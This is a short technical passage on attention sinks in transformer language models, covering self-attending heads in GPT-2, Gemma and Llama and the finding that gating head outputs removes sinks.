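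Heads can also limit mixing by attending strongly to the current token instead of a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns* found that heads putting at least 40% of their attention on the current token made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Most heads in Llama had sinks, and these self-attending heads made up more than a tenth of the heads without sinks.

Qiu and colleagues, as cited by Liu and colleagues, found that adding a gate to each head's output removes attention sinks from language models and makes training more stable. Sinks disappear when a head has a direct way to reduce its output, which supports the idea that they let heads switch off. This does not show that training produces sinks to prevent collapse, since a head may also need to switch off when no earlier token contains anything useful for the current one.
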